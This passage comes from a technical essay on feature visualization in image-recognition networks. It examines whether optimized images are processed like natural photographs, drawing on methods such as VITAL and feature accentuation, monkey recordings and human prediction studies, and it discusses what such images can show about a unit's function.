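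The image that reaches this maximum may not be a natural one. In the toy unit with three inputs, dog photographs gave (3, 0, 0) and printed pages gave (0, 0, 3). The Pearson correlation is 1 between two photographs of the same kind and −0.5 between a dog and a page. If half the unit's photographs are dogs and half are pages, each photograph's correlation with the set averages 0.25. The blend (8, 0, 8) correlates at 0.5 with every photograph, which is the maximum, even though no photograph activates both the first and third inputs.

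A score above the natural level therefore means that an image is close to the average of its class, even if no photograph causes the same combination of activations. Comparing each image with its nearest photograph would distinguish the blend from real photographs, because the blend's best match is 0.5 and every real photograph has a match of 1. This problem is less of a concern for accentuated images than for images made from noise, because accentuated images start from one photograph and a large enough penalty keeps them near it.

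### Matching activations instead of maximizing them

VITAL starts from a random image and adjusts it so that its activations resemble those of reference photographs. For a class unit, Görgün and colleagues use 50 random training photographs of the class. For an inner unit, they cut photographs into patches and use the 50 that activate the unit most, with at most one per photograph.

The program compares the activations of one channel at a time. It sorts the values from each reference photograph by size and averages the sorted lists. It then assigns these averages to positions in the new image by rank, so the position with the highest activation gets the highest target. Suppose a channel has four positions and two reference photographs give (0, 0, 6, 2) and (8, 0, 2, 0). Their sorted lists are (0, 0, 2, 6) and (0, 0, 2, 8), which average to (0, 0, 2, 7). If the new image currently gives (3,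 7, 1, 4), its targets are (0, 7, 0, 2). The loss is the average squared difference between activations and targets, here (9 + 0 + 1 + 4)/4 = 3.5. The program adds these losses over several layers and changes the image to reduce the total. Mild penalties on noise and on large pixel values keep the image smooth.

Sorting the activations lets the program control how often a feature appears without restricting where it appears. Moving an ear to a different corner adds no penalty, but filling the image with ears does, because they would produce many high activations where photographs have only a few. This discourages the repetition common in conventional visualizations.

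For inner units, VITAL instead sorts activations multiplied by their relevance, so that it does not copy irrelevant activity, such as the response to grass in photographs of birds.

ResNet50 assigned 2,997 of VITAL's 3,000 class images (99.90%) to the intended class. This is limited independent evidence, because the method favors the intended class even though it never directly raises the class score. ResNet50 calculates its class scores from the average of each channel in the last block, and matching the sorted activations of that block also matches these averages. In the four-position example, the two photographs have averages of 2 and 2.5, and the targets average 2.25. An image that matched every channel perfectly would get the reference photographs' average score for each of the 1,000 classes, so the intended class would almost certainly come first.

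An experiment with contaminated references supports this explanation. When Görgün and colleagues added 5, 10 or 20 photographs from outside the class to the references, the network still assigned more than 99.8% of the optimized images to the intended class. CLIP, a separate model that compares images with text, recognized the intended class in 66.6% of the images made with clean references, but in only 47.3% of those made with 20 added photographs. The network's own classification was therefore insensitive to a clear decline in the images.

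For inner units, VITAL's images excited the unit slightly more on average than the 50 control photographs did (a mean activation difference of 0.16), and a random VITAL image had a 0.56 probability of exciting the unit more than a random control. Conventional visualizations excited the units less than the same controls did. However, VITAL had copied activations from patches that the researchers selected because they excite the unit, so a strong response is expected here too.

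Neither result shows which path VITAL images take through the network, because classification and the unit's activation both describe only the end of that path. Görgün and colleagues did not compare VITAL images with photographs layer by layer the way Geirhos and colleagues did.

### What passing the test can prove

A method that optimizes closeness to natural activations should pass a test of that closeness. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with one of their own measures, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the late-layer activations of generated images and photographs. VITAL scored far better on it than conventional methods, but the measure is, in their words, "aligned with our objective".

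VITAL might still fail the path test, because the test compares activations position by position and sorting discards position. VITAL also sorts each channel separately, so it does not directly require the ear and snout channels to respond near each other, as they would for a photograph of a dog. The test should use photographs that VITAL had not used as references.

The objection applies more directly to feature accentuation, which starts from a photograph and penalizes departures from its activations in the first Inception module. Images with identical activations in that module also have identical activations in every later layer. Small differences can grow as they pass through the network, as adversarial examples show, but a score near the natural level is still unsurprising and mostly confirms that the penalty works.

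The score above the natural level is more informative. The penalty pulls each image toward one photograph, and a perfect copy of that photograph would on average score no higher than any other photograph. To score higher, the optimization had to move activations toward what the rest of the class shares, without access to the other photographs. So near a photograph of a class, raising the class score seems to strengthen activations that are typical of the class. The best evidence comes from the middle layers, because the objective favors agreement in the last layers anyway.

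*Feature Accentuation* applies the path test only to images accentuated toward the class they already belonged to. Accentuating photographs toward a different class would be a stricter test. If photographs of cats accentuated toward "airplane" came to resemble photographs of airplanes in the middle layers, the starting photographs could not explain the match.

Another way to avoid the circularity is to show the images to a system that took no part in making them. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with macaque monkeys in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons*. They recorded from face-selective areas in the inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects. For each recording site, they fitted two models of its responses to photographs, one based on a standard ResNet-50 and the other on a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. The two models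 predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

Prince and colleagues then used feature accentuation to turn each of ten photographs into a series of 11 images, which a model predicted would gradually raise or lower the site's response. In the first monkey, predicted and actual responses correlated at 0.855 on average for images made with the robust network, but only 0.470 for those made with the standard one. In the second monkey, the values were 0.711 and 0.308. The researchers tested only five sites in each animal.

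If the accentuated images were equivalent to ordinary photographs, two models that predict brain responses to photographs equally well should have performed similarly on them. The difference suggests that accentuation still changes images enough that a model's accuracy on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to its accuracy on the accentuated ones. The experiment measured responses in the brain, not in the networks' inner layers, so it does not show that the images took an unnatural path through either ResNet.

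### Natural activations can still mislead

Photographs contain things that merely accompany the cause of a unit's response. Activation maximization was meant to leave these out, but a method that keeps activations natural may copy them. Görgün and colleagues normally use no relevance weights for class units. When they added weights for the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the picture concentrated on the cap and the color of the spore print, which the network apparently relied on. The unweighted picture was closer to what a person would expect of a whole mushroom. They describe this as a trade-off between a picture that is easy to understand and one that is faithful to the network's reasoning.

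The same issue arises with image generators. Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, which turns noise into a realistic image in many small steps, to apply their formula for weighing an image's activation against its probability. At each step, their program adjusts the image slightly to raise the chosen activation. They tested it on 100 features that an auxiliary network had extracted from DINOv3, a more recent vision network. Human raters gave the sets of images an average of 2.92 out of 4 for how clearly they conveyed a shared concept, compared with 1.92 for MACO, at similar activations. Zhou and colleagues did not compare paths through the network either. They acknowledge that a preference for natural images can hide "non-natural but model-relevant evidence", meaning unusual patterns that the network responds to.

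An optimized image can also be misleading about the photograph it was made from. *Feature Accentuation* accentuates a photograph of an iguana toward the classes whose units the photograph inhibited most. One of these was "school bus", and the iguana acquired features of a school bus. A viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had detected something like a school bus in the original photograph.

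The researchers did not run the path test on this image, and passing it would not solve the problem. If the altered iguana activated the same inner units as photographs of school buses, it would correctly show how the network responds to school-bus features, but the original photograph would still lack those features. Accentuation finds a change that would increase a unit's activation, which may have little to do with what caused the unit's existing activation. It can also miss a feature that is present, because a photograph that already shows the feature perfectly would hardly change.

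The proposed remedy is to hide the changes wherever the original photograph did not contribute to the unit's activation. An attribution method, which estimates how much each region contributed, supplies a value v for every region. The opacity of the altered image in that region is then

(v − P₁) / (P₂ − P₁)

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. P₁ and P₂ are percentiles of the attribution values across a large set of photographs. Scaling each photograph separately would make even its weakest responses look strong, while a common scale can hide a photograph's changes completely. For the iguana, that should remove the school bus, provided that the attribution method is accurate.

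Accentuation is more useful when a unit did respond to the photograph. For example, Inception-V1 misclassified a barber shop as a truck, and the accentuated image suggested that the network had interpreted a wrinkled curtain as the truck's side. In a user study on 50 inner units, participants correctly chose which of two images would excite a unit more 58.4% of the time after seeing an accentuated image, 55.9% after seeing the photograph that excited the unit most, and 50.3% without any explanation.

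## What a different route implies for reading a unit's function

Geirhos and colleagues conclude from their test that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". The argument has two premises:

1. A visualization explains how a network processes natural images only if the network processes the visualization along a similar path.
2. Networks do not process visualizations and natural images along similar paths.

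The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The evidence that the paths differ comes from class units of Inception-V1, where similarity stays near 0 in most layers. This evidence has the weaknesses of any comparison of raw activations. Even if it were perfect, it would not show whether an explanation requires a similar path.

Geirhos and colleagues base this requirement on what other researchers have said visualizations can do, such as show what a network detects or looks for. They interpret these statements as claims about natural images. They also concede that "understand" and "explain" are vague and that their definition won't suit everyone. Whether the requirement is reasonable depends on what someone wants to learn from the visualization.

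### Three claims about a unit

Someone who sees a visualization full of feathers could draw at least three conclusions:

- **Feathers can excite the unit.** At least one image with this pattern causes a high activation.
- **Feathers usually excite the unit.** When a photograph activates the unit, feathers are normally the cause.
- **The network computes the unit's activation from feather parts.** Earlier units detect barbs and shafts in photographs, and the unit combines their outputs.

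The claim about what can excite the unit does not depend on the path, because running the image through the network and reading the unit's activation is enough to test it. In the toy unit with a fur detector and a texture detector, the optimized image without fur shows that the texture detector can excite the unit, which the dog photographs could not. This would be useful to someone who wants to know how an attacker could trigger the unit.

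*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies activation maximization to a model that predicts brain activity. The model predicted that one optimized image would activate the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph would. The paper cautions that this stronger response does not mean the model treats the image as a face "in any everyday sense".

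A different path is a reason to doubt that a visualization shows what usually excites a unit, but it doesn't refute that claim. The toy unit's visualization is misleading because photographs excite the unit through fur. In another network, though, one set of feather detectors might respond to natural colors and another to the garish colors of visualizations. A photograph and a visualization would then activate different earlier units, but a viewer who concluded from the visualization that the later unit responds to feathers would be right.

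Optimized images of class units can show the right content. Zhu and Cangelosi visualized the ladybug unit in four networks, and all four images showed red and black spots. The unit's label confirms that this content is correct, whatever path the images took through the network. An inner unit has no label to check against, so the path matters more as evidence of its function.

The case for requiring a visualization to follow a similar path to natural images is strongest when it is used to explain how the network computes a unit's activation. That explanation must identify the earlier units involved, and a visualization that works through different units would identify the wrong ones for photographs. The paths need not match in every layer, though. If a visualization and a photograph activated different edge detectors but the same detectors for whole feathers, the visualization could still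 help explain the later layers.

Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion is therefore well supported as a claim about computation in the networks and layers where visualizations and natural images take different paths. Visualizations may still be informative about units, and Geirhos and colleagues call them a useful tool for analyzing what networks represent.

### Why a peak says little about ordinary images

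A visualization can also mislead when it takes the natural path, because it shows only where the unit's response is highest. Consider two functions of a single number x between 0 and 1:

f(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) and g(x) = min(1, 2x)

| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| g(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both functions have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so a picture of the peak would be the same for both. (A very slight slope in the flat parts would make these points the only minimum and maximum.) If photographs have values of x between 0.2 and 0.5, f gives 0 for all of them, while g rises from 0.4 to 1. Someone who knew only the two extremes could do no better than guess 0.5 at x = 0.5, which is wrong by half the range for either function.

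Geirhos and colleagues use functions of this kind to prove that any method that predicts a unit's activations from only its maximum and minimum will, for some neural network and some input, be off by at least half the unit's range.

The path test cannot detect this problem. Suppose x is the activation of a single earlier unit. A photograph with x = 0.4 and a visualization with x = 1 both act through that unit, but the visualization doesn't show whether the photograph has any effect.

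*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) mentions a related criticism, that a picture of the feature that activates a unit most strongly may leave out other features that activate it to, for example, 70% of its maximum. If photographs rarely contain the strongest feature, these weaker ones could account for most of what the unit does in practice.

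### Why passing the test is not enough

A visualization can pass the path test and still give the wrong idea of what a unit detects. In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass. A unit responds to the grass and not to the cows, but its visualization shows realistic cows on grass. The network would process this image much like the photographs, so it would pass the test, and a viewer could easily conclude that the unit detects cows.

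The test can score a misleading visualization higher than an accurate one. Suppose a layer has four units, which respond to grass, cows, sky and roads, and the target unit takes input only from the grass unit. A photograph gives the activations (5, 5, 1, 0). A visualization with a cow gives (5, 5, 0, 1), and one with only grass gives (5, 0, 0, 1). Both visualizations excite the target equally, but the cosine similarity with the photograph is 0.98 for the misleading one with the cow and only 0.69 for the accurate one. Weighting each activation by its relevance to the target would remove this advantage, but the visualization with the cow would still pass. A better check would be to measure the unit's response to a cow on a beach and to an empty meadow.

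Geirhos and colleagues point out that photographs that strongly excite a unit pass the test by definition (more precisely, on average) because they are natural images. They can still mislead in the same way. In the example above, the photographs that excite the grass unit would all show cows.

*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) studies this problem in a vision transformer, using features from a sparse autoencoder. This auxiliary network rewrites a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers usually interpret such a feature by looking at the image patches where it is most active. But a transformer mixes information across patches, so a different patch may be causing the activation.

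Han and colleagues estimated how much each patch contributed to a feature's activation. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth but needed eyes and a nose to appear together. When they inserted patches into images, the patches chosen by contribution restored or suppressed the features better than the patches with the highest activation.

Someone could also manipulate which photographs a unit responds to most. The added signal that Geirhos and colleagues used to alter visualizations could control the unit's response to, say, the 5% of photographs that excite it most. Those photographs would then show something unrelated to the unit's usual behavior.

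### Whether people can predict a unit's response

If a visualization supports a claim about what usually excites a unit, people who see the visualization should be able to predict which photographs will excite that unit. Borowski and colleagues tested this on inner channels of Inception-V1. In their main experiment, participants saw nine images that strongly excite a channel and nine that excite it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would excite it strongly.

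The ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials when the example images were visualizations, and in 92% when they were photographs. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without examples, their accuracy was close to the chance level of 50%. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the accuracy gap between visualizations and photographs was larger, at 72% versus 91%. Experts did no better than laypeople.

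Visualizations therefore contain information about which photographs excite a unit. But the two photographs in each trial came from opposite extremes of the channel's activation, so the task was easier than predicting the channel's response to ordinary images. The theorem about minima and maxima does not contradict this result, because it concerns the worst case, and people's guesses may happen to work for the units of a particular trained network.

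Geirhos and colleagues offer different paths as a "candidate explanation" for why visualizations helped less than photographs. This is plausible but untested, because the path test covered class units, while Borowski and colleagues studied inner channels. Nobody seems to have measured how similar the paths are for those channels.

A simpler explanation is that the participants had to judge photographs, and example photographs resemble other photographs more than visualizations do. Some of that resemblance may have nothing to do with what causes the activation. If a channel responds to fur and its top photographs show dogs on lawns, a participant can often choose correctly by looking for a lawn. The 92% may therefore partly reflect features that accompany the cause. Researchers could test the path explanation by measuring path similarity for many units and checking whether people do worse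 on units with lower similarity.

### Straighter optimization and easier interpretation

People could learn more from a unit's peak if the unit behaved simply. If its activation were a linear function of the pixels, the gradient would be the same for every image, so a change that raised the activation for one image would raise it by the same amount for any other. Geirhos and colleagues therefore asked whether people find units that are closer to linear easier to interpret.

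The experiment used 84 units of Inception-V1 for which an earlier study had measured how well people could tell strongly exciting images from weakly exciting ones. For each unit, activation maximization started from each of the 20 photographs that excite the unit most and ran for 512 steps. The experiment recorded the angle between the gradients of successive steps, where smaller angles mean that the optimization follows a straighter path.

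Units whose optimization followed a straighter path in the first few steps tended to be easier to interpret (Spearman's r = −0.36, p = 0.001). The correlation is negative because a smaller angle means a straighter path. The angles account for only about 13% of the variation in the units' interpretability ranks (r² = 0.13).

The correlation weakened when Geirhos and colleagues included later steps. A second measure, the images' average distance from a straight line between the first and last image, did not correlate with interpretability (r = 0.02, p = 0.86). They also examined many different numbers of steps, which made a strong correlation more likely to appear by chance. They call the evidence very preliminary.

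The optimization steps are a sequence of images, not a path through the network, so this result doesn't show that similar paths make units easier to interpret. If the result holds up, it would fit the idea that a unit's behavior on images close to photographs matters more than its behavior at peak activation, since the early steps are closest to photographs.

### Recommended practice

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it. They also recommend combining visualizations with other methods, including photographs from the dataset, and running the path test on every new visualization method. They advise against relying on visualizations when auditing a model that someone else trained, because its developer could have manipulated them.

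This largely agrees with the method's proponents. In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described feature visualization as "one of the fundamental building blocks" of interpretability, to be combined with additional tools. The path test mainly adds a specific reason for caution and a way to measure the problem.

How much more evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim:

| Claim | What the visualization provides | How to confirm the claim |
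|---|---|---|
| The pattern can excite the unit | Direct evidence | Measure the activation of the finished image |
| The pattern usually excites the unit | A hypothesis | Examine photographs with high, middling and low activations, then add or remove the pattern in some of them |
| The network computes the activation from certain earlier units | A hypothesis | Silence those units and measure the response to photographs |

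Photographs that activate a unit moderately are important because those that activate it most are extreme cases too. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) cites Fong and Vedaldi (2018), who argue for this reason for showing images from several levels of activation.

If a new visualization method fails the path test, that is a reason not to use its images to explain how the network processes photographs. A pass is less informative, particularly if the method was designed to keep activations natural. Geirhos and colleagues warn that even combining visualizations with photographs can fail, because other researchers have shown how to manipulate a unit's top photographs without changing its visualization.

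### Current practice

The path test has not become routine. None of the following 2025 and 2026 studies appears to have used it, although all use optimized images to study units or larger concepts.

Zhu and Cangelosi compared visualizations from three convolutional networks and one vision transformer. They concluded that the convolutional networks build objects up from local parts, while the transformer combines information from the whole image even in early layers. The designs of the two kinds of network make this plausible, but the visualizations could also differ because the networks respond differently to optimization. Comparing the activations they produce with those produced by photographs would help to tell these explanations apart.

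Görgün and colleagues visualized the three channels in ResNet50's last hidden layer that were most relevant to the class "pineapple". The visualizations showed groups of fruit, which they interpreted as a sign of overfitting, since many of the training photographs show pineapples in groups. The relevance scores support the choice of channels, but the claim about overfitting needs a further test, such as comparing the network's accuracy on single pineapples and on groups.

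In addition, 58 people rated how well visualizations matched a word or a set of photographs, and described some of them in their own words. The paper's method did much better than the alternatives. This shows that people can recognize what is in the visualizations, but not whether the network processes them like photographs.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) comes closest to the confirmatory use that Geirhos and colleagues advise against. It uses visualizations to validate concepts associated with classes such as "chain saw" and "golf ball", and reports that the visualizations reflect those concepts. It also shows the photograph segments that most strongly match each concept, so the visualizations are not the only evidence. But agreement between the two may only mean that the same pattern can activate the concept in both kinds of image.

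Other studies have used different checks. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares visualizations from different layers of several models, including a transformer with random weights. This control shows that the patterns come from training and not just from the architecture, but it does not test whether photographs take the same path as the visualizations. *SALVE* (2025) visualizes features from a sparse autoencoder and relies on penalties and random transformations of the image, which do not constrain the activations between the image and the feature.

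Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite the finding that networks process synthetic images differently. They still use visualizations, but alongside several quantitative measures and maps of where a concept appears in an image. Their results show why one successful check is not enough. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect 148 concepts from a ResNet50's activations, and the probes averaged 81% accuracy. They then trained a second set using only images without the concept, with the first probes' false alarms as the positive examples. These probes still reached 74%, so much of the first probes' accuracy could come from things that accompany the concept.

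Medical researchers have also been cautious in their claims. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) visualized the classes of a transformer that recognizes tissue types in microscope images. Four pathologists tried to identify the tissue in real and generated images. Agreement among the pathologists was 0.75 for real images and 0.31 for the visualizations, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Gustav and colleagues describe the generated images as "exploratory summaries of learned patterns rather than causal explanations".

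They also came close to running a path test. One of their measures compares the activations of generated and real images across several layers, and they calculated it with four networks, including the one they were studying. But the measure sums the layers into a single distance, and they used it to see whether a computer could substitute for the pathologists. It would have been a path test if they had reported each layer separately and used the distances between real images of the same class and of different classes as reference levels.

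Inner units and autoencoder features have no labeled photographs, so researchers could run the test with photographs that activate the unit or feature at several levels. Photographs that activate other features in the same layer would provide the lower reference level. This would show whether a visualization resembles the images that normally activate the unit or feature, although any misleading correlations in those photographs would affect the result.
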